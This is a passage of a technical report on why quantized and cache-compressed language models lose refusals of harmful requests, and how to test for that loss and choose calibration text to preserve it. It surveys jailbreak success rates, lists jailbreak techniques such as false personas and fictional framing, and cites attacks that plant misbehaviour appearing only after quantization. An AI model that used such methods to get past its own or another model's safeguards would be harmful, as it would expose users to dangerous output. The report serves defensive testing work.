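The difference in software is a more serious problem. Banterhearts ran the baselines and the GGUF models in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the GPTQ and AWQ models in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The report says both used the same prompts and templates, but the two programs can still differ in how they apply a chat template, and a missing template marker could reduce refusals even without rounding error.

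The quality scores give some reason to suspect such a difference. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 1B improved by 8.5 points on one measure of text quality and 27.3 on another. According to Kadadekar, the quality tests consisted of tasks such as summarization, question answering and code generation, yet Banterhearts attributes the improvement to the model answering harmful prompts at length. Rounding weights to 4 bits rarely makes a model much better at summarizing, but a change in prompt format could easily alter both its summaries and its refusals. Running the 16-bit models in Transformers on the same prompts would show how much of the refusal loss is due to quantization.

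### Smaller changes in other studies

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found much smaller changes in English. Before testing its own method, the study quantized three chat models to 4 bits with plain GPTQ and AWQ, using the calibration data from each method's original paper (C4 web pages for GPTQ). The table shows changes from the full-precision model in percentage points. An increase is bad in the two attack success columns. The three MultiJail columns show the share of safe responses in each language, so a decrease there is bad.

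| Model and method | Do-Not-Answer, attack success | HEx-PHI, attack success | MultiJail English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | +2.9 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | +2.6 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | +0.6 | +1.3 | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | −0.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | +0.2 | +2.3 | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
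| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |

Seven of the 18 English results improved after quantization, and the largest decline was 4.6 points. HEx-PHI has only 300 instructions, so its largest change, 2.3 points, is about seven instructions. All 12 results in Korean and Arabic got worse. A team whose users write in those languages would have more reason to consider safety calibration than one that serves only English speakers, but it would have to test in those languages to know whether it needs it.

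GPTQ quantization may have damaged the Llama model more broadly. The model's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while the AWQ version lost less than a percentage point. MultiJail also has a category for irrelevant or nonsensical answers, so the share of safe responses can fall without an increase in harmful ones.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and had six judge models score about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with,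 whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. These results are reassuring about AWQ at 4 bits, but the study did not test GPTQ at 4 bits.

*QuantiBias* (2026) likewise found that quantized models still refused harmful requests and did not start refusing harmless ones. However, they volunteered stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions, which a test of refusals would have missed.

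Other studies do report losses. *Q-resafe* (2025) measured an attack success rate of 42.4% for AWQ at 4 bits and found that safety after quantization depends on the dataset used. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 1.5B refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote one at 4 bits. The 4-bit model used NF4, a format with a fixed grid and no calibration text. A single prompt is weak evidence, but the example suggests that a quantized model can lose a refusal without ordinary calibration text being the cause.

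### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model size | GPTQ and AWQ precision | Scoring | Calibration text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar; Banterhearts | 1.2–7.6 billion | Both 4-bit | Phrase search and AI judges | Default |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | 7–8 billion | Both 4-bit | Trained classifiers and an AI judge | As in the original GPTQ and AWQ papers |
| Prasad and Pal | Nine models, including one of 3 billion | GPTQ 8-bit, AWQ 4-bit | Six AI judges | Not varied |

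Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. The largest losses in the first study were in models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and Prasad and Pal found the clearest loss in a model with 3 billion. *Critical Weight Protection* also cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones.

But size can't explain the results for Qwen2.5 7B, which appears in two of the studies. Banterhearts reports that the model's refusal rate fell by 19 points with GPTQ and 14 with AWQ. In *Critical Weight Protection*, the model's English results changed by 2.3 points or less with either method. Both studies used 4 bits and ordinary calibration settings, so the remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the scoring and the software. The model may be closer to complying with AdvBench requests and jailbreaks than with most of the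 Do-Not-Answer instructions, to which the full-precision model gave a harmful response only 3.2% of the time.

The scoring method alone can make a model appear to refuse more or less often. At Q2_K, a GGUF setting with about 2.5 bits per weight, Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate was 36.8% by phrase search, down from 93.6%, but 97.7% by the judge's scoring. For Llama 3.2 3B at about 3.5 bits, the rate rose from 76.4% to 95.0% by phrase search but was 100% both times by the judge's scoring. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it, but some reported gains may reflect only a change in wording.

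Bit width also matters, but mostly when it is very low. In the GGUF models that Banterhearts tested, refusal rates as scored by the judge changed little down to about 4.85 bits per weight. At 2.5 bits, the largest drop was about 9 points, while Phi-2's refusal rate rose by about as much. A developer choosing between 4-bit and 3-bit GPTQ should therefore measure refusals at both.

None of these studies varied the calibration text, so they show what can happen to refusals under ordinary calibration, but not whether the text was the cause.

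### When the refusal direction survives

Researchers can often find a refusal direction inside a chat model, usually by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Kadadekar compared this direction in the 16-bit, GPTQ and AWQ versions of the six models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, stayed above 0.97 in every quantized version, including those that had lost the most refusals.

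Other internal measurements were no better at identifying the damaged models. *Technical Report 146* found that AWQ made models less certain of the first token of their response and GPTQ made them more certain, yet both methods produced versions that refused far less often. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this ratio was no higher in the models with large hidden losses than in the others.

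One possible explanation is that cosine similarity doesn't measure how far harmful prompts push a model's activations along the refusal direction. Suppose the push averages 10 units and the model refuses when it passes 6. If quantization shrinks the push to 5 units without changing its direction, the cosine similarity is still 1, but the model no longer refuses an average harmful prompt. Kadadekar suggests measuring the size of the push in future work.

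The difference in software offers a simpler explanation. Kadadekar measured the refusal direction in Hugging Face versions of all the models, including the 16-bit ones, but compared refusal rates between Ollama and Transformers. If a difference in prompt handling caused much of the refusal loss, the refusal direction would still have looked intact.

Safety calibration brings a layer's activations on harmful requests closer to the original ones. If quantization has barely rotated the refusal direction, correcting its angle won't restore many refusals. GPTQ's reconstruction error also includes changes in size, so safety calibration could still help if the refusal signal has shrunk. It can't help if the cause is the template or the software. A lower reconstruction error on harmful requests therefore doesn't prove that a repair worked, and developers also need to count refusals.

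### A test protocol

The full-precision and quantized models should run in the same software, with the same chat template, system prompt and length limit. Comparing the token lists that reach the two models is a quick way to catch formatting differences. If the full-precision model is too large for the team's usual hardware, renting a bigger machine for a few hours is better than comparing results from different programs.

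For the main comparison, both models should use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Without the randomness of sampling, a changed answer is easier to attribute to quantization. The team should then repeat the test at the temperature its users will get, with several responses per prompt. Prasad and Pal found that higher temperatures made vulnerable models much less consistent, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Their measure of inconsistency reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0.

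The harmful test prompts should come from a source that contributed nothing to the calibration set. A random split of one dataset isn't enough, because the two halves may contain near-copies of the same request. *Critical Weight Protection* used AdvBench to find the weights it protected and other benchmarks to test the result, and safety calibration should separate its sources in the same way. Separate sources are especially important because, as Li and colleagues found, the weights that seem important for safety depend heavily on which harmful prompts researchers use to find them.

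The test also needs harmless prompts with alarming words, such as those in XSTest, a set of 450 harmless and harmful prompts. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) used XSTest on models with 16-bit weights and a compressed KV cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. With the cache at 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had refused before compression. The model had largely stopped distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

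Someone also has to check that the outputs make sense. In *Critical Weight Protection*, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text when quantized with SmoothQuant, which stores weights and activations in 8 bits. The classifiers still gave that model an attack success rate of 100% on both Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI. Scoring each response as a refusal, a harmful answer, a harmless answer or nonsense avoids this mistake. Two judges from different model families are better than one, and a person should read the responses they disagree on, along with a random sample of the rest.

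The calibration set is a random sample, so the team should quantize the model several times with different draws of ordinary text. Banterhearts tested one checkpoint per model and method, so its results don't show how much refusals vary between draws. If five models calibrated on ordinary text lose between 1 and 5 points, a single safety-calibrated model that loses 2 points is no evidence of an improvement. Comparing five draws of each kind, with matching ordinary text where possible, would be fairer.

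A round-to-nearest version is easy to add because it needs no calibration text. If it keeps refusals that GPTQ loses, then GPTQ's corrections on ordinary text are probably doing harm, as they did in the example with two weights, and a different calibration set may help. If both lose about the same number of refusals, the grid may be too coarse. Safety calibration could still recover some refusals, but more bits or smaller groups might be more reliable.

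### Counting the prompts that flip

Since both models answer the same prompts, the team can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that it uses 520 harmful prompts, the size of AdvBench, and gets these results:

| | Quantized model refuses | Quantized model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-precision model refuses** | 460 | 30 |
| **Full-precision model complies** | 4 | 26 |

The refusal rate falls from 94.2% (490 prompts) to 89.2% (464 prompts). Thirty prompts change from refusal to compliance and four change from compliance to refusal, a net loss of 26 refusals, or 5 percentage points. The other 486 prompts have the same outcome with both models.

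McNemar's test uses only the prompts that flipped. If quantization had no overall effect on refusals, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. With *b* flips to compliance and *c* flips back, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 4)² / (30 + 4) ≈ 19.9

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 19.9 less than once in 100,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss runs from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated samples would give a statistic of only about 8.6, because that method doesn't account for most prompts getting the same result twice.

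A smaller test could easily miss the same loss. With 63 prompts, the size of one custom test set that Xu and colleagues used, these flip rates would produce about four flips to compliance and perhaps one flip back. The net loss would again be about 5 points, but the test statistic would be only 1.8, and the confidence interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 12. An exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a probability of 0.375 for a result at least this lopsided. Even with no flips back, six prompts would have to flip to compliance, a loss of 9.5 points, for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold.

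At the flip rates in the example, roughly 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Detecting a net loss of 2 points with the same total share of flips would take about 1,300 prompts. Banterhearts used 220 harmful prompts per version and calculated that its tests could reliably detect only losses of 18.3 points or more. A paired analysis of the same responses might have detected smaller losses.

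Xu and colleagues report a different figure, the share of the full-precision model's refusals that turn into compliance. In the example, that is 30 out of 490, or 6.1%. This measure leaves out prompts that flip from compliance to refusal. If 30 prompts had flipped each way, it would still be 6.1% even though the refusal rate had not changed. A report on safety calibration should count the flips in each direction, and developers should read the prompts that flipped, since 30 lost refusals about one subject call for a different response from 30 scattered ones.

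The test treats the prompts as a random sample and the quantized model as fixed, so a clear result shows only that this checkpoint refuses fewer requests of this kind. Judging whether GPTQ with ordinary text generally causes such a loss in that model requires the results from the other calibration draws.

### Losses from the key-value cache

A model can also lose refusals after its weights have been quantized well. Its attention layers store two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this key-value cache can take up more memory than anything else, and many serving programs can store it in fewer bits.

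Xu and colleagues tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They left the weights at 16 bits and compressed only the cache. The results varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 90.3% of the AdvBench requests that it had refused before, Mistral 7B with 15.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B with 0.8%. Gemma 2 9B was almost unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits.

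Perplexity predicted refusal loss poorly. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, while Llama's reached 31.0 at 3 bits even though it lost just 1.7% of its refusals. Refusal loss also appeared in vLLM with settings developers use in practice. With an 8-bit floating-point cache, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals in one format and 7.1% in another.

Changing GPTQ's or AWQ's calibration text does not address this loss. The text affects how the quantizer stores the weights, but the serving program rounds the keys and values anew in each conversation. The fixes that worked in the study changed the cache. Keeping the cache at 16 bits in Qwen's first two layers reduced the lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced them from 15.2% to 7.3%.

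A developer who tests a GPTQ model in vLLM with a compressed cache could blame the quantized weights for refusals lost to the cache. Running four tests, with the original and quantized weights each using a 16-bit and then a compressed cache, separates the two effects. If refusals disappear only with the compressed cache, the developer should change the cache settings, not the calibration set.

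## Choosing the harmful prompts and the responses

If tests show that a quantized model refuses fewer harmful requests than it did before, a team that wants to try safety calibration has to find harmful requests and decide what response, if any, to include after each one. Most of the evidence on these choices is indirect, because the relevant experiments mainly measured accuracy and several used quantizers other than GPTQ and AWQ.

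### Where the prompts come from

AdvBench, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are the obvious public sources. According to *Q-resafe*, AdvBench's instructions cover profanity, graphic depictions, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal suggestions. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from a group at Peking University, are far larger and include answers that annotators labelled as safe or unsafe.

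| Dataset | Size | Harm categories | What follows each prompt | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 instructions | Not labelled | Opening words of a compliant answer | MIT |
| BeaverTails | About 334,000 question–answer pairs | 14 | Answers labelled safe or unsafe | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | About 265,000 question–answer pairs | 19, with three levels of severity | Answers labelled safe or unsafe | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

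The CC BY-NC licence forbids commercial use, so a company should get legal advice before using either of the larger datasets to quantize a product. AdvBench's MIT licence allows commercial use, but the dataset is small and many of its instructions are requests for much the same thing. A script that copies both AdvBench columns would also put the beginnings of harmful answers into the calibration set.

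AdvBench is more useful for testing than for calibration, because many studies of quantized models report results on it, and a team that calibrates on it can't fairly compare its results with theirs. Calibrating on BeaverTails and testing on PKU-SafeRLHF would separate the calibration and test data only weakly, since the two datasets are sister projects.

Calibration and test prompts can overlap even when they come from different files or official splits. Jiang and colleagues took their calibration documents from the training splits of benchmarks and still found matches for some test questions in their calibration files. Some of the matches were generic phrases, and the effect on accuracy is unknown. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) screened every calibration prompt for *SAGE*, a 2-bit quantizer, against all their test sets and removed the overlaps. For harmful requests, the screening should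 also catch paraphrases, because requests for the same thing, such as a bomb recipe, tend to be similar.

### Which kinds of request to include

Calibration text seems to help most with tasks like those it contains. Jiang and colleagues found this when quantizing to 2 bits with SignRound V2, which adjusts its rounding over many steps. Adding benchmark questions to generic text raised accuracy by 3.86 points on the three targeted tasks, but by only 0.20 points on five unrelated tasks. Closely related text also helped. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, questions from two science benchmarks raised accuracy by 1.5 points more than MMLU's own training questions did.

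If refusals behave similarly, direct requests about weapons might help preserve refusals of direct requests about drugs, but do less for a request hidden in a role-play. The calibration set should therefore also include jailbreak wording. Xu and colleagues used 19 direct requests and 23 jailbreaks to choose settings for the key-value cache. The jailbreaks used false personas, fictional framing, false claims of authority, gradual escalation and altered characters. These techniques are a reasonable starting point for a calibration set too.

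Prompts in other languages are worth adding only if the original model refuses harmful prompts in those languages. The results in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* imply that, before quantization, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to 83% of the English prompts in MultiJail, but to only 32% of the Arabic and 15% of the Korean ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave safe responses to 81% of the prompts in both Arabic and Korean, so it had more safe responses to preserve, and GPTQ lowered those rates by 7 to 9 points.

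Multi-turn conversations also matter, because a harmful request that follows three friendly exchanges produces different activations from the same request on its own. These conversations use many tokens, though, so a small calibration set can hold only a few.

A team could also favour the kinds of harmful request that the model tends to stop refusing after quantization. It would quantize the model using ordinary text, run it on a pool of harmful prompts kept apart from the final test, and then calibrate on prompts similar to those the quantized model no longer refused. Jiang and colleagues chose their benchmark questions similarly, from the kinds of task that had suffered most in a trial at 2 bits. Their mixture gained 1.93 points on average, compared with 1.46 for a mixture of questions chosen without such a trial. The second mixture also left out the generic text, so the difference may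 not come from how the questions were chosen.

### What should follow the request

GPTQ and AWQ treat a response only as more input tokens, so the choice of response determines which activations they try to preserve.

About five times as many harmful requests fit into the same number of tokens if the calibration data leaves out the responses, but then it doesn't include the text of the refusals.

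A stock refusal, the same sentence pasted after every request, is short and certain to be harmless. But the model may never use that wording, and hundreds of copies would add nearly identical inputs to the calibration data. Refusals from a dataset are more varied, but another model wrote most of them. In BeaverTails, the label "safe" also covers answers that give harmless advice without refusing.

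The full-precision model's own refusals should match deployment best, because a chat model in use processes the user's message and then its own words. Suppose the model would normally begin with "I can't help with that", but the calibration text begins with "As a responsible assistant, I must decline". Every later token in the example then follows an opening the model would rarely produce, and the quantizer preserves activations that seldom occur in use. If the full-precision model generates the refusals with its usual chat template, their wording, length and language match its normal output. Generating a few hundred short responses takes little computing time.

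This step also shows which requests the original model answers. The team should leave those out, since calibration on them would preserve compliance.

A compromise is to keep only the first sentence of each refusal. If each request takes 20 tokens and the start of the refusal takes 25, 582 examples fit into a 10% safety share of the usual calibration set, compared with 262 if the refusal takes 80 tokens. Shortening the refusals this way is reasonable if the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses, but it would miss models that begin with an apology and then comply.

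### Evidence for self-generated text

Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, had models write their own calibration text, given only the token that marks the start of a text. They tested five models at 4 bits and averaged the results over five calibration sets from each source. With GPTQ, replacing C4 web pages with self-generated text raised Gemma 2B's mean accuracy from 58.7% to 59.9% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 66.8% to 65.9%. With AWQ, the same replacement changed no model's mean accuracy by more than 0.3 points.

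These results provide little evidence about refusals, because text that a model writes without a prompt reads like web pages, with few harmful requests and no chat template. It was also slightly less varied than real text on some measures. Giving the model prompts solves the first problem and reduces the second, because each prompt leads to a different response.

Later studies used prompts, mostly with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) compared Wikipedia text with a model's own solutions to maths problems as calibration data for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison for Qwen3-4B. Both studies quantized the weights to 3 bits.

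| Model and method | Accuracy with Wikipedia text | Accuracy with the model's own maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GPTQ | 28.3% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AWQ | 32.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 28% | 65% |

The Qwen3-4B model also needed far less text to reach its answers, about 12,000 tokens instead of 30,000.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* explains why GPTQ gained more than AWQ. The same channels had the largest activations on both kinds of text, but the activations as a whole formed clearly separate groups. AWQ relies mainly on the size of each channel's activations, so it had less to gain. If refusals differ from web text in the same way, safety calibration should matter more for GPTQ than for AWQ.

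These comparisons changed the subject, the format and the author of the text at once. None of the studies isolated the effect of the author, which would require giving the same prompts to the model and to another writer, then calibrating on each set of responses. The case for the model's own refusals over those in a dataset therefore rests on the argument about matching activations. The practice is still spreading. Yan and colleagues used it for SAGE, *RECAP* (2026) used it for a method that also compresses activations and the key-value cache, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) used it for GPTQ.

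### Reasoning before the refusal

A reasoning model may decide to refuse partway through its reasoning. Calibration text that goes straight from the request to the refusal leaves out the tokens where the model decides, and it places the refusal after a context that doesn't occur in use. The public datasets contain no reasoning in the model's own style, so the full-precision model has to write it. Yan and colleagues turned on thinking mode for their reasoning model and kept the reasoning along with the final answers.

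Some chat templates delete earlier reasoning when they format a finished conversation, so developers should check that the reasoning is still in the token list. They should also read a sample of it, because a model may work out harmful details in its reasoning before it refuses.

Reasoning makes each example much longer. With 300 tokens of reasoning between a 20-token request and an 80-token refusal, only 65 examples fit into 26,214 tokens, compared with 262 without reasoning. Stopping each example after the first sentence of the refusal saves little, because most of the tokens are reasoning. The team would have to choose prompts whose reasoning is short, accept fewer examples or enlarge the set.

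### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

If alarming words appear only in the harmful requests in a calibration set, the quantized model could refuse more harmless questions, because rounding errors that cancel out on harmful requests may not cancel out on harmless ones.

Suppose a row of weights contributes to refusing and receives two inputs, one for alarming words and one for harmful intent. On a harmful request, both inputs are 1. On "How do I shoot a portrait in low light?", the first is 1 and the second is 0. If the two weights have rounding errors of +0.3 and −0.3, the errors cancel on every harmful request, so the reconstruction error there is zero. But on the photography question, the row's output is 0.3 too high, which pushes the model towards refusing.

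GPTQ's corrections easily produce such pairs. Adding the photography question with a helpful answer would add 0.3² = 0.09 to the reconstruction error, which would make GPTQ less likely to produce this pair. Ordinary chat text may already contain enough harmless uses of "shoot" and "kill" to have the same effect, and only a test of over-refusal can show whether more are needed.

The full-precision model should generate the answers to these prompts too. If it refuses a harmless one, the team should drop that example. XSTest is the natural test for this kind of refusal, so the team should take the calibration prompts from another source or write a few dozen itself.

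### Q-resafe's three datasets

*Q-resafe*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, varied how harmful the text given to quantizers was. It used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 4 and 8 bits, with three kinds of data:

- The benign data came from ordinary UltraChat conversations.
- The indirectly harmful data had ten examples with no toxic content that encouraged the model to obey every instruction.
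- The directly harmful data had ten AdvBench instructions with harmful answers.

Before quantization, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. The table shows the rates after quantization, with 4-bit first and 8-bit second.

| Model and method | Benign | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AQLM | 18.5% / 17.1% | 75.5% / 73.3% | 77.4% / 75.3% |
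| Llama 2, LLM-QAT | 16.9% / 15.1% | 82.9% / 76.1% | 71.2% / 65.4% |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | 42.3% / 41.7% | 83.4% / 76.7% | 85.3% / 83.2% |
| Gemma, AQLM | 25.3% / 23.7% | 69.9% / 60.4% | 55.4% / 53.8% |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 20.7% / 18.4% | 68.4% / 63.5% | 52.9% / 50.1% |
| Gemma, QLoRA | 39.4% / 37.1% | 68.6% / 64.0% | 61.3% / 58.9% |

Ten harmful examples had a very large effect, but all three methods involved training on them. LLM-QAT trains the model's weights while simulating low precision. QLoRA trains small matrices added to a quantized model. AQLM stores weights as combinations of learned codes, and the study used it with fine-tuning.

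Training causes much of the damage even without quantization. In the study, fine-tuning the unquantized Llama model on the ten directly harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100 examples, the rate reached 80.3% for the unquantized model and 81.9% for the 4-bit AQLM model. For Gemma, the rate was higher for the unquantized model (70.0%) than for the AQLM model (66.0%).

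The indirectly harmful column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the study tested the models in that column with a system prompt that demanded absolute obedience. The benign column lacks a control, since the study gives no result for an unquantized model fine-tuned on UltraChat.

*Q-resafe* also tested AWQ, but wrongly lists it as needing no dataset, although AWQ uses a small calibration sample to set its scales. Because of this error, the study didn't vary AWQ's calibration text and reported the same figures in all three columns: 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits for Llama, and 17.9% and 17.7% for Gemma.

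Those figures come from a decoding attack, a harsher test that tries many sampling settings to find one that produces a harmful answer. Under the matching setting, the unquantized Llama model already had an attack success rate of 25.1%, so 4-bit AWQ added about 17 points to reach roughly 42%. A separate comparison of bit widths gives 17.4% for the 4-bit AWQ model and lists UltraChat as the dataset.

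The remedy that *Q-resafe* proposes trains the quantized model further, so its success doesn't bear on calibration text either.

### Harmful answers without training

The results for AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA don't show that harmful answers would hurt plain GPTQ or AWQ, which never train on them.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this distinction. They calibrated 2-bit SignRound V2 on multiple-choice questions and changed which answer the text marked as correct. SignRound V2 uses gradients to adjust its rounding, but its objective, like GPTQ's, is to match the original model's outputs. Correct markings raised mean accuracy by 1.60 points over generic text, wrong markings by 1.44 points and no markings by 0.88 points. If the method had learned the answers, the wrong markings should have hurt accuracy. However, the questions still listed the correct option among the others, and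 picking a wrong letter is a much smaller change than writing a page of harmful instructions.

Williams and colleagues think self-generated text is unlikely to create new safety problems in the compressed model, because any harmful content in it must already have been encoded in the original model's weights. This argument doesn't apply to harmful answers from other sources.

Harmful answers in the calibration data could still make a quantized model comply with a request it would otherwise narrowly refuse, because quantization might preserve compliance better and refusals worse. No experiment here measured this effect for GPTQ or AWQ. Since harmful answers offer no clear benefit, leaving them out is the safer choice.

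### Who supplies the text

Many teams download a model that someone else has quantized and never see the calibration text. Others load a public dataset by name, and its owner can change it later. Saving the exact text and the version of each dataset lets a team repeat the quantization and investigate any loss of refusals.

Researchers have shown that attackers can exploit quantization, mainly by tampering with the model. *Q-resafe* cites work from 2021 and 2024 in which attackers prepared a model that behaved normally at full precision and misbehaved once quantized. Kadadekar also cites this kind of attack. Careful choice of calibration text can't be relied on to prevent it, because the fault is already in the weights.

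The risk from tampered calibration text seems to depend on the quantizer. *Q-resafe* shows that ten bad examples can ruin a method that trains on them. GPTQ and AWQ should be harder to subvert, because the calibration text only affects how they round the weights. When Williams and colleagues calibrated 4-bit GPTQ on random tokens instead of C4, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on Gemma 2B, Phi-2, OPT 6.7B and Mistral 7B. But they didn't test refusals, and text designed to weaken refusals could do more harm than random tokens. Running the refusal tests on the quantized model would be a better safeguard than inspecting the text alone.

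### A sample calibration set

The following calibration set is for a chat model that doesn't write out its reasoning. The set has the usual total of about 262,000 tokens. I chose its 10% safety share only for illustration, the lengths are rough guesses, and no experiment has tested this mixture.

| Content | Source of the prompts | Examples | Tokens each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests in English | BeaverTails, if the licence permits | 130 | 100 | 13,000 |
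| Requests with jailbreak wording | Written by the team | 25 | 250 | 6,250 |
| Harmful requests in users' other languages | Written or translated by the team | 40 | 120 | 4,800 |
| Harmful requests after several turns | Written by the team | 6 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Written by the team | 50 | 250 | 12,500 |
| Ordinary chat | UltraChat | As many as fit | Varies | 111,600 |
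| Web pages | C4 | As many as fit | Varies | 111,600 |

The web pages stay as they are. All other examples use the model's own chat template and the system prompt planned for deployment, and the full-precision model generates the responses. The team removes harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, then replaces them to keep the totals the same.

Results from other quantizers give some support for mixing general text with text closer to the model's use. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) found that the best calibration text for 2-bit models depended on the task. Broad text was best for answering questions, while reasoning and code were better for generating longer text. It recommends an even mixture of reasoning and web text as a default.

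The team can join several examples end to end to fill sequences of 2,048 tokens, as Yan and colleagues did. It should spread the refusals among the ordinary conversations. If twenty refusals were joined in a row, the last would look like part of a conversation in which the model had already refused nineteen times, unless the software stopped attention from crossing between examples.

The team also needs a control set that replaces the harmful requests with ordinary chat but keeps the same template, the same number of tokens and responses from the same model. The chat template alone might restore some refusals, so comparing the sample set only with plain C4 would not separate the template's effect from that of the harmful requests.

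## How much safety data to add

No published experiment appears to have added harmful requests, with or without refusals, to the calibration set of plain GPTQ or AWQ while keeping everything else the same. So there is no tested proportion of safety data to recommend. *Q-resafe* varied the text for three quantizers that train on it, but not for AWQ. Other experiments changed the compression method or the kind of text, so their results can help researchers choose which proportions to test, but can't support recommending one.

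### The closest experiments

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared calibration on refusals with calibration on harmless text, but for pruning rather than quantization. They deleted the half of the weights with the lowest Wanda scores from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. One calibration set paired AdvBench requests with refusals written by the Llama 2 model. The other contained harmless instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows attack success rates on 100 other AdvBench requests.

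| Model and type of attack | Before pruning | Pruned, refusals | Pruned, harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain request | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 2, altered sampling, chat template | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2, altered sampling, no template | 27% | 26% | 31.6% |
| Llama 2, adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama 3, plain request | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, altered sampling, chat template | 5.4% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
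| Llama 3, altered sampling, no template | 4.6% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, adversarial suffix | 1% | 4% | 13% |

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker optimizes to make the model comply. The models pruned with refusals did better in seven of the eight comparisons and equally well in the other. Their mean accuracy on five ordinary tasks was 1.7 points lower for Llama 2 and 0.3 points lower for Llama 3.

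This is encouraging for safety calibration, but the test was easy. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, where many requests resemble each other. The scoring program counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, and calibrating on refusals may have preserved those phrases. The study also compared only safety shares of 0% and 100%, so it gives no information about values in between.

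Chhabra and Khalili attribute the safety lost in pruning to changes in the refusal direction, but their own comparison doesn't fit that explanation well. In Llama 2, the refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.35 after calibration on refusals and 0.54 after calibration on harmless text. In Llama 3, they were 0.73 and 0.90. In both models, the version whose refusal direction had moved further resisted attacks better.

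GPTQ may be more sensitive to calibration text than Wanda. Wanda uses the text only to decide which weights to delete, while GPTQ uses it to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded. SparseGPT, a pruning method closely related to GPTQ, makes similar adjustments. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) removed 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT and with Wanda. The gap between the best and worst calibration sets was 18.8 points for SparseGPT and 4.4 for Wanda. However, removing 60% of the weights does far more damage than rounding them to 4 bits, so there was much more damage for good calibration text to prevent.

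A side experiment in *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) used plain GPTQ to quantize Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, with calibration data from C4 and from two collections of sentence pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it.

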